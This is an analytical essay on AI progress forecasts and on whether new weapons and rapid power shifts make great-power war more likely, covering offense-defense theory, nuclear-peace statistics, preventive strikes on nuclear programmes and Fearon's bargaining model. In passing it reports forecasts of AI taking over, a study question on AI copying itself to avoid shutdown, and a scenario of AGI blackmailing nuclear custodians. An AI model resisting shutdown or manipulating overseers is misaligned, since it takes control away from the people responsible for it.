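The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, whose forecast about drones was also good, was one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

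Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower AI progress than occurred. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early the next year it was unclear whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in test scores linearly. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings, so a forecast that the score will go from 10 to 12 percent will be far too low. Extrapolation itself caused neither mistake, and a forecaster who had extended the newer trend on a logarithmic scale would have done well.

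Todd's results support the claim that AI-focused analysts judge AI progress better than generalists do. But over 18 months of rapid progress, anyone who habitually expects rapid progress will score well, just as sceptics would have in a slowdown. In earlier years the errors were less one-sided. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that reviewed Metaculus forecasts about AI, cites a 2021 study of 64 questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

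Some prominent predictions from AI leaders have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four of five settled forecasts as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is small and hand-picked, and forecasts are scored against strict deadlines. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as only slightly optimistic, so the two scorings conflict less than they seem to.

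AI's abilities far exceeded expectations, but most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on overall economic output or employment. A state's military power might also lag behind its AI's abilities, for many of the same reasons.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a system on the market would have to outperform a professional who ranks above 90 percent of their peers in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened,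 expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but expected it in 2047.

The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore lower than the date alone suggests:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

The security professionals in the IST survey gave a median date of 2032 for human-level AI, much sooner than this panel of mostly AI experts, though IST defined the term differently. If AI-focused analysts are right that the shock is close, the panel has been slower to recognize it than IST's group of former generals and officials.

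The median expert on the panel thought that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed, which was already close to that forecast.

The AI 2027 team has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its scenario had AI taking over coding and then all AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

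One reason for that change shows how sensitive such dates are. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and now thought it was every 4. Over two years the difference is large:

- 2^(24 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 21 times longer
- 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 64 times longer

In November the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of their original scenario. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of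 arriving before 2029.

Others revised their views the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and complains that many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, a news site for defence professionals, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

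These revisions are evidence that recent progress surprised well-informed people. They don't yet count as successful forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast about 2027 in 2026. People who read the same METR report and talk to one another are also likely to revise in the same direction, so these five revisions are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

Superforecasters sometimes expect change sooner than other groups do. On a question about their own field, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on one test by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters were slow too. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI had probably drawn level with skilled humans on the test by July 2026. A year earlier,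 de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### From test scores to war

The four AI results in the persuasion tournament show what a good capability forecast can and cannot prove. For each result, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly it favours the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives:

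2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. The real odds are much lower because the same burst of progress in language models lay behind all the results. Even so, someone who had shared the superforecasters' view of AI should now think a fast and disruptive arrival more likely, and so raise their estimate of s, the chance of a transformative technology shock.

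The same results provide little evidence about w1, the chance of a great-power war if the shock comes. An analyst who puts w1 at 20 percent had as much reason to expect AI to score well on a mathematics test as one who puts it at 6 percent, so the likelihood ratio between their views is about 1, however many tests AI passes.

Speed could matter indirectly. If Brundage is right that the Cold War became safer only after years of learning, a technology that arrives faster would leave governments less time to learn, and w1 should rise. But benchmarks can't test that claim about the Cold War.

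In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed up on the tournament in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruiting 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. But the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation by then, compared with 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

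Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the most useful was whether testers would find AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities mattered even less. The groups disagreed about what goals AI would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The researchers had picked people who disagreed, and the subject was AI destroying humanity, not war between states. But how well governments would respond is also central to the dispute over war, and people who have watched AI pass tests have no obvious advantage in judging that.

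Experts on the institute's standing panel also consider an AI-related catastrophe much less likely than AGI. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), even though their earlier answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by then.

A good scored record on war from an AI-focused analyst would be much better evidence about w1. The results that Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo report cover AI's abilities, use and revenue. Dubach judged Aschenbrenner's political forecasts as a reader, without scoring them.

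The persuasion tournament will provide one small test. Its participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon with heavy casualties by 2030. Suppose one of them said 1 percent and another said 4 percent. If nobody uses such a weapon, the evidence favours the first by only:

0.99 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.03

About 75 separate questions like this would all have to resolve without nuclear use to favour the first forecaster by ten to one. A single use of a nuclear weapon would favour the second by four to one.

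Scoring w1 itself is harder because it is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An AI system could quickly produce thousands of estimates of w1, but nobody could check them until the shock had happened, and then there would be only one outcome to check them against.

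## Comparative studies of whether new weapons make great-power war more likely

Nobody can yet score forecasts of w1, so researchers have to study what happened after earlier weapons spread. Some have compared a few major technologies in detail. Others have run statistics on pairs of countries, or listed the attacks that states made on one another's nuclear programmes. Their results give little support to the idea that new weapons by themselves cause great-power war, but they show that governments sometimes attack a weaker enemy to stop it from getting a new weapon.

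### When attacking looks easier than defending

The main theory connecting technology to war draws heavily on Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attackers have the advantage over defenders, and when states cannot tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones.

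Jervis measured the balance between offense and defense partly by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose one state spends $100 million on such forces and the two then take turns responding to each other. If offsetting a dollar costs 80 cents, the first response is $80 million, the second is $64 million, and the tenth is about $11 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, the tenth response is about $619 million, even though neither state wants a war. Jervis also considered whether a state would do better to attack or defend with the forces it already has. If attacking is better, both sides in a crisis have a reason to move first.

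The two conditions give four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Most dangerous | Some rivalry, but both sides can be safe |
| States can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest |

AI could easily end up in the top row, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them.

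In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He gave ten reasons. For example, states seize territory because it is easy to take, or because they need a buffer against neighbours who might do the same. They also negotiate less, keep more secrets and worry more about shifts in power. Van Evera tested the theory on ancient China and on Europe and the United States since 1789, and concluded that it "has the attributes of a good theory".

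However, Van Evera's balance includes geography, military doctrine and alliances as well as weapons, so his results could hold even if technology had little to do with them. The United States, for example, has been hard to conquer mainly because of two oceans and weak neighbours.

In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model the balance between offense and defense mathematically. In their model, moving from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one ends a peaceful equilibrium between states, but a greater offensive advantage does not always leave them worse off. For example, a war that an attacker wins quickly may destroy less than a long stalemate, so the risk of war can rise while the harm it does falls.

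### Lieber's four technologies

The political scientist Keir Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the theory on technology alone. To avoid judging a weapon by who won the war, he classified weapons by the rule that inventions that make armies more mobile should help attackers and those that add firepower should help defenders. He then looked at how four major technologies since 1850 affected both the fighting and the decisions to go to war.

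| Technology | What the theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Easier attack, more war | Prussia used them to assemble its armies in 1866 and 1870, but defenders could use them too, and Bismarck's reasons for war were political |
| Rifles and modern artillery | Easier defence, less war | Attacks became extremely costly, but the great powers still went to war in 1914 |
| Tanks | Easier attack, more war | Germany defeated France quickly in 1940, but Hitler had decided to expand before his generals adopted the plan that won |
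| Nuclear weapons | Conquest almost impossible, less rivalry | The superpowers avoided direct war but competed fiercely for forty years |

Technology clearly affected how armies fought, though less neatly than the rule predicts. Lieber found much less evidence that it determined whether states went to war. In his later book, *War and the Engineers*, he likewise argues that technology neither causes nor cures international conflict, and that states fight over power.

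The nuclear case fits this conclusion least well. The superpowers' arms race is a problem for the theory, but the theory did predict that they would avoid war, as they did for forty years. Lieber's strongest case is the tank, because Hitler could not have been responding to an advantage that his own generals did not yet expect.

Four technologies are also too few to reveal even a large effect. Suppose great powers have a 2 percent chance of war each year, and a new weapon doubles it for twenty years. The chance of at least one war in that time is:

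- 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent if the weapon has no effect
- 1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56 percent if it doubles the risk

With four weapons, we would expect a war to follow 1.3 of them in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Chance could easily hide a difference that small. Lieber's account of why leaders chose war is therefore better evidence than the number of wars, but it depends on how he interprets the documents.

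James Fearon compared offense-defense theory with more than three centuries of European wars in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and found mixed support for it. Studying a longer period provides more wars to count, but it also requires treating armies with muskets and armies with missiles as comparable. Even since 1850, great powers have fought one another only about ten times, which is too few to separate the effect of weapons from that of other changes.

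### What leaders believed in 1914

Supporters of the theory reply that leaders act on what they believe about weapons, whether or not it is true. If so, rifles and machine guns could have made defence stronger while leaders' faith in attack still helped to start a war. Van Evera explains 1914 this way, pointing to the "cult of the offensive" in European armies. When leaders think conquest is easy, he argued, they react faster and more strongly to threats, and they guard their plans more closely because an enemy could gain more from knowing them. Germany's army, for example, planned to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. By most accounts the German chancellor learned of this only at the end of July, too late to affect his diplomacy.

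Jack Levy, another political scientist, gives more weight to Russia's growing strength. Citing the historian Fritz Fischer, he writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A government that thought striking first would decide the war would have had reason not to wait. Lieber, who uses recently available archives, also doubts that Germany's leaders were under any illusion about the war, and he argues that they chose it even though they expected it to be long and terrible.

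The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A rival's growth is more frightening if conquest is easy, so Van Evera can count Germany's fear of Russia as support for his own theory. The German government also had a political reason to wait for Russia, since it could then tell its people that they were defending themselves. The best evidence against Van Evera would be proof that the decision-makers understood how strong defence had become, but historians still disagree about whether they did.

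If Van Evera is right, the risk of war depends on what Washington and Beijing think AI can do, even if they are mistaken. Weisiger and Mueller warn of this danger.

### Counting wars between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the four technologies to study with statistics, because researchers know roughly when each state acquired them. Researchers usually treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation and compare pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. They try to account for other influences, such as distance and alliances.

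Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fell sharply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that war and lesser military disputes were both more likely when only one state had them.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, overturned the two findings about war. They point out that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight each other. No record of history could support such a number. Even 200 countries make only 19,900 pairs, so fifty years would provide fewer than a million observations:

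19,900 × 50 = 995,000

A figure this extreme usually arises when one group in the data had no wars. The best-fitting estimate of the odds is then zero, and the software reports whatever tiny number it had reached when it stopped calculating. Using methods better suited to the data, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, as Rauchhaus had found, but not more war. Bell and Miller think this is because states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons.

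"Not significantly less likely" is a weaker result than it sounds. A rough count shows how little evidence there is. From 1949 to 2000 there were about 630 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel from 1967 and India and Pakistan from 1998, and leaving out South Africa's short-lived arsenal. Suppose the bomb had no effect and such pairs fought once in 500 years on average. We would then expect:

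630 ÷ 500 ≈ 1.3 wars

The actual number was one, if the 1999 fighting in Kargil counts as a war. A count of about one is consistent with both the view that nuclear weapons prevent nearly all wars and the view that they have no effect. Many of the pairs were also allies, such as Britain and France, and were very unlikely to have fought anyway.

The states that build nuclear weapons also differ from other states. Some want the bomb because they have dangerous enemies, and others are great powers with interests everywhere. Both kinds would have more disputes than most countries even without it. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that Bell and Miller did not deal properly with these differences because they analyzed all pairs of states together. After accounting for the differences in other ways, Suh found much weaker evidence that the bomb makes states more aggressive, but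 robust evidence that it protects them by making other states less likely to start disputes with them.

Nuclear weapons may also change what kind of conflict states choose. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that two nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, as the superpowers did by arming opposite sides in other countries' wars. They think earlier studies got mixed results by leaving out such conflicts.

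*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), which Robert Trager co-wrote, is closer to the dispute over AI. It compares pairs of nuclear-armed states in which neither side had a reason to strike first with pairs in which one side might. The pairs with no reason to strike first had many more military disputes, apparently because they were less afraid that a small clash would turn nuclear. If AI let one state find a rival's submarines, both might therefore become more careful about small clashes. But any clash would be more dangerous, so this result alone doesn't show whether the overall risk would rise or fall. Other statistical tests of the same idea have been inconclusive.

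### Attacks on nuclear programmes

This work is mostly about states that already have the bomb, while AI-focused analysts worry most about the period just before one side gains a decisive weapon. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) studied that period for nuclear weapons in *Conventional Wisdom?* and found that the path to the bomb is often violent, even though having it brings many benefits.

The closest parallel to bombing a rival's data centres is bombing its reactors. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reviews the cases since 1941 in which governments attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The table below combines his cases with the later strikes on Iran and Israel.

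| Target | Attacked by | Considered by, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (a plant in occupied Norway) | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991 and 1993; United States and Britain, 1998 | |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984; Israel and the United States, 2025 and 2026 | |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | |
| Israel | Iraq, 1991; Iran, 2026 | Egypt, 1967; Libya, 1981 |
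| China | | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 |
| North Korea | | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 |
| Pakistan | | India, 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 |
| India | | Pakistan, 1984 |
| South Africa | | Soviet Union, 1970s |
| Soviet Union | | Some American officials, 1950s |

Fuhrmann's cases up to 2000 include five attacker-target pairs, counting allies as one attacker, in which a state struck a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In seven more pairs, a government seriously considered such a strike but held back. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria added a sixth pair in which a strike took place. Some attackers struck the same target repeatedly, so there were 16 separate attacks between 1942 and 2007. The count of seven is probably too low, since governments have little reason to reveal plans they never used.

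Most of the early attacks took place during wars that had already begun for other reasons. Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 are the clearest cases of a state attacking to stop a rival it was not already fighting, and neither led to a larger war. The 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Some plans that were never carried out could have been far more dangerous. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead.

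Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for statistical patterns in attacks on nuclear programs, and plans for such attacks, from 1941 to 2000. Their results offer some support to AI-focused analysts. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers, who were willing to accept serious consequences if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Attacks or plans for them were more likely when the two states had fought before. Other researchers later got the same result on past fighting when they reran the calculations with the original data, though this does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case correctly.

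The consequences a country expects to suffer for attacking seem to matter more in the individual cases than in the statistics. Fuhrmann writes that the United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India feared condemnation. One possible reason for the difference is that few of the targets could do much harm to the country that attacked them, so the data include little of the kind of retaliation that nuclear-armed China could threaten.

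Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 even though nobody had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), by October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Its officials then openly threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. They hoped this would deter an attack, but as Iran's other forces weakened, the programme prompted one.

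The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the United States hit three sites and used its largest conventional bomb for the first time, on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. International inspectors were monitoring all three sites under existing agreements, and the head of their agency said they had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that American intelligence had concluded in March that Iran was not building one. The attackers therefore acted on what Iran might soon be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to think about a rival's AI in much the same way.

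The war that began in 2026 also included an attack on Israel, which has an estimated 90 nuclear warheads. The Cipher Brief's *How Close the Iran War Came to a Nuclear Disaster* describes strikes that March on Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Arak and Yazd. Iran responded to the Natanz strike by firing missiles at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona. The missiles hit the town of Dimona, about eight miles from the centre, and injured more than twenty people. Iraq had also fired missiles at the centre in 1991 and missed.

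Israel's arsenal did not protect it from attack, but Iraq and Iran were each already at war when they attacked, and they were not trying to stop Israel from getting the bomb. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025 was also part of an existing war. No state in the table began a war by attacking a nuclear-armed great power's weapons programme. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when it seriously considered striking China, which had first tested a bomb five years earlier. American officials debated preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War and decided against it.

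*Unfair Fights*, a study of conflicts over nuclear programmes, gives a reason for this pattern. It found that preventive attacks were most likely when a dominant power faced a rising state that was still weak. States already close to equal were not especially likely to fight as one overtook the other, probably in part because such a war would be more damaging. Israel and the United States had much stronger conventional forces than Iraq, Syria or Iran when they attacked those countries. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of superiority over the other.

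Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could create it. But in the race he describes, the losing state has the motive to attack and would have to attack the stronger side, which was not the case in any of the strikes on Iraq, Iran or Syria.

The nuclear cases also suggest that an attack is more likely when the attacker can easily do lasting damage. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one reactor, so Israel could set back the whole programme in a single raid. Fuhrmann warned years before the 2025 strikes that Iran had at least six important sites and would be a harder target. A government could likewise make its AI programme a less tempting target by spreading it over many data centres, though this might slow it somewhat.

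### Whether technology creates the will to escalate

New weapons and war can appear together because leaders who expect a war buy weapons for it. Germany built tanks in the 1930s under a government that already wanted to expand, so the dates alone don't show that the tanks made Germany aggressive.

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), Caitlin Talmadge studied three Cold War cases to see whether new technology had driven escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. She found little sign that it had. Technology was more often an intermediate step than the main cause, giving leaders who were already willing to escalate a way to do so.

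Her study is about wars becoming more intense, so it offers less evidence about how they begin. Its three cases also come from a period without a nuclear war, so they cannot show what would push a government into one. Even if she is right, new technology could matter a lot. For example, a leader might want to destroy an enemy's missile submarines during a war but be unable to find them. Better sensors could remove the only obstacle to an attack the leader already wanted. Leaders have had no such opportunity since submarines became hard to find, so we do not know how many would take it.

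Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also thinks that new technology's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on politics. He expects it to strengthen stability if the United States and its allies adopt it, because they support the existing order. But a Chinese general who saw American forces learning to track Chinese submarines could not be sure that the United States only meant to preserve that order. This is the security dilemma Jervis described. China might respond by building more missiles or putting them on higher alert, even if the United States did not intend to attack.

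## Theory on power shifts, war and AGI

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. A state may know things about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal, because its rival expects it to bluff. Or the two states may find a deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. The second problem can cause a war even between governments that agree on all the facts, and it underlies most fears of a preventive war over AGI.

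### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose the United States is a year away from a large military lead and promises China that it will never use this lead to demand concessions. Even if the promise is sincere, no court can enforce it, a later president may not feel bound by it, and breaking it will be easier once the lead exists. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. China might therefore prefer to fight now, while its chances are better.

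To see when this happens, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control of an island. The rising state wins with probability p1 if they fight this year and p2 if they fight later. The winner keeps the island forever. War does c of damage to the declining state, and a benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit this year. With δ = 0.9, holding the island forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

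By fighting now, the declining state can expect:

(1 − p1) ÷ (1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ[(1 − p2) ÷ (1 − δ) − c]

The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

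δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 5, the right-hand side is 0.05, and war follows once p2 exceeds 0.55 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.61. With the same δ and p1, the left-hand side reaches only 0.4 even if the rising state becomes certain to win, so no shift in power is large enough to cause a war if c is above 40, which is four times the value of holding the island for ever.

An even chance of winning something worth 10 is worth 5, so a war that costs 40 leaves the declining state 35 worse off on average. Choosing that war can be rational only if peace would be even worse, because the stronger rival would go on to take much more than the island. If the island is all the rival can ever take, the declining state can hold it this year, give it up next year and still come out 1 ahead. War then also requires 5 − c to be greater than 1, so any cost above 4 prevents it.

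A Chinese leader who thinks AGI will make China lose its claim to Taiwan is in the second position, and fairly modest losses from war should be enough to deter an attack. A leader who thinks AGI will let Washington overthrow the Chinese government is closer to the first. Aschenbrenner assumes leaders will fear losing everything.

### Speed and uncertainty

The condition compares this year with next year, so the speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose c = 2 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 70 percent. If this happens within a year, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13, far above the 0.02 needed for war. If it takes four years, at five points a year, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005 in the first year and lower in later years. The declining state then has no reason to attack, however low the cost of war.

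Even when power shifts slowly, the rising state would have to let its rival have three quarters of the stake in the first year to keep the peace, compared with 30 percent if power were not shifting. Governments can divide fishing rights or tariff revenue in such proportions, but it is hard to see how they could do the same with Taiwan.

The speed at which AI could shift power is the best theoretical reason to take AI-focused analysts seriously. Brundage expects AI to transform the strategic position within weeks or months. Most earlier shifts between great powers, such as Germany's rise before 1914, took decades, so a long record of peaceful shifts would be only partly reassuring about a much faster one.

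Nobody knows p2 in advance, and uncertainty affects the two kinds of leader differently. If c is still 2 and AGI will either change nothing or make the rising state certain to win, a leader who could lose only the island should attack when the chance of certain defeat is above about 26 percent. For a leader who could lose far more, the threshold is about 16 percent. The first leader's threshold is higher because limited losses make a small chance of total defeat less frightening. Both thresholds lie between the estimates of Delaney, who puts the chance that a sole developer of superintelligence gains a decisive advantage above 50 percent, and the reader who put it below 10 percent.

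Uncertainty can also cause a war that neither side would want if both knew the facts. A government may know that its AI programme is going badly, but it cannot prove this without opening its laboratories, and a rival might think any admission of failure was a trick.

### What nuclear weapons do to the numbers

A cost of 2 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. If the expected cost of retaliation raises c to 20, even the leader who fears losing everything should attack only if the chance of total defeat is above about 56 percent. In his 2025 paper in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon in effect argues that c will stay high and that p2 will not get close to 1. A state that falls behind in AI will still have its nuclear weapons, so its rival will not be able to conquer it next year either.

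Fearon considers several things AGI might do and how a state could respond. If AGI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, their owner could isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If it built a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he doubts that nuclear strategy would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

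His case against a disarming first strike begins with complexity. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Suppose this takes 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent

If each step were 99.99 percent reliable, the chance would be about 90 percent. The attacker would need to know which figure was right but could not find out by testing. A first strike on a nuclear power happens once, so the attacker could not improve it over years of use, as engineers can with an air traffic system. AGI could run better simulations, but Fearon points out that nobody would have real data to check them against.

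The targeted state would also adapt. Fearon thinks American missile defences helped to prompt Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences could not stop. A colleague suggested to him that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, those carrying missiles could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A general who fears that AGI will predict the next attack can choose its direction at random.

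Fearon's argument is more convincing about the long run than about the transition. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and bureaucracy. New submarines take many years to build. He also thinks some countermeasures would be dangerous themselves, and bombs hidden in a rival's cities would surely be among them. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. But an attacker needs time too, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

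Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats superintelligence as impossible because it is hard to picture. But it does not give a government a value for p2, and it does not address most of Fearon's case, which depends on the difficulty of testing and the number of available countermeasures. Fearon also argues that if we may credit AGI with any power we can imagine, the only sensible policy is for a government to destroy all work on it everywhere, including its own, since nobody could trust any government with such power.

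### Attacks that cost less than a war

Fearon's 1995 condition assumes an all-out war, but a government can slow a rival's AI by less drastic means. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats and missile strikes, aimed at data centres, power plants, chip factories, researchers or the AI models themselves. He notes that some of these would demand very little of the attacker, so even a tiny chance of success might tempt it. The victim might also be unable to prove who was responsible, which weakens any threat to retaliate.

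Suppose an all-out nuclear war would mean a loss of 40 for the attacker, and an act of sabotage has a 5 percent chance of leading to one. The expected loss from sabotage is then 0.05 × 40 = 2, low enough for a preventive motive to matter. The prospect of nuclear war can therefore deter an invasion without deterring a cyberattack that might lead to war. But sabotage also achieves less. Fearon's model assumes that the winner keeps the stake for ever, whereas wrecking a data centre might delay a rival by only a few months.

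The target's size and how spread out it is matter here, as they did in past strikes on nuclear programmes. Mueller thinks governments should protect their AI industries with defences, concealment and spare capacity. Governments have to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

Mueller also distinguishes wanting to attack from deciding to attack. For an AI race to cause a war, it has to give leaders a motive, and deterrence then has to fail. He thinks most discussion of AI and war concentrates on the motive. China's leaders might not have one. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and count on putting them to use faster. If so, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

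The leading state can also have a preventive motive. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, notes that a country that already had AGI might attack to keep others from catching up. It would then be using its new strength as its rivals had feared.

### Whether more information would help

Kreps sees the main danger in the uncertain years before AGI, and she assumes this period will last another 15 to 30 years. She argues that similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She would prefer faster progress, as long as governments could see enough of it to form similar expectations. AGI could then help leaders simulate how a blockade or a round of sanctions might escalate.

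This would help with the first of Fearon's two problems, private information, but not necessarily with the second. Suppose c = 2 and China fears that p2 will be 70 percent. If China learned that the true figure was 52 percent, it would lose its reason to attack. If it learned that 70 percent was correct, it would still have a reason to attack, even though both governments agreed on the facts. Transparency makes peace more likely when fears are exaggerated, but it could make war more likely if leaders had been too complacent.

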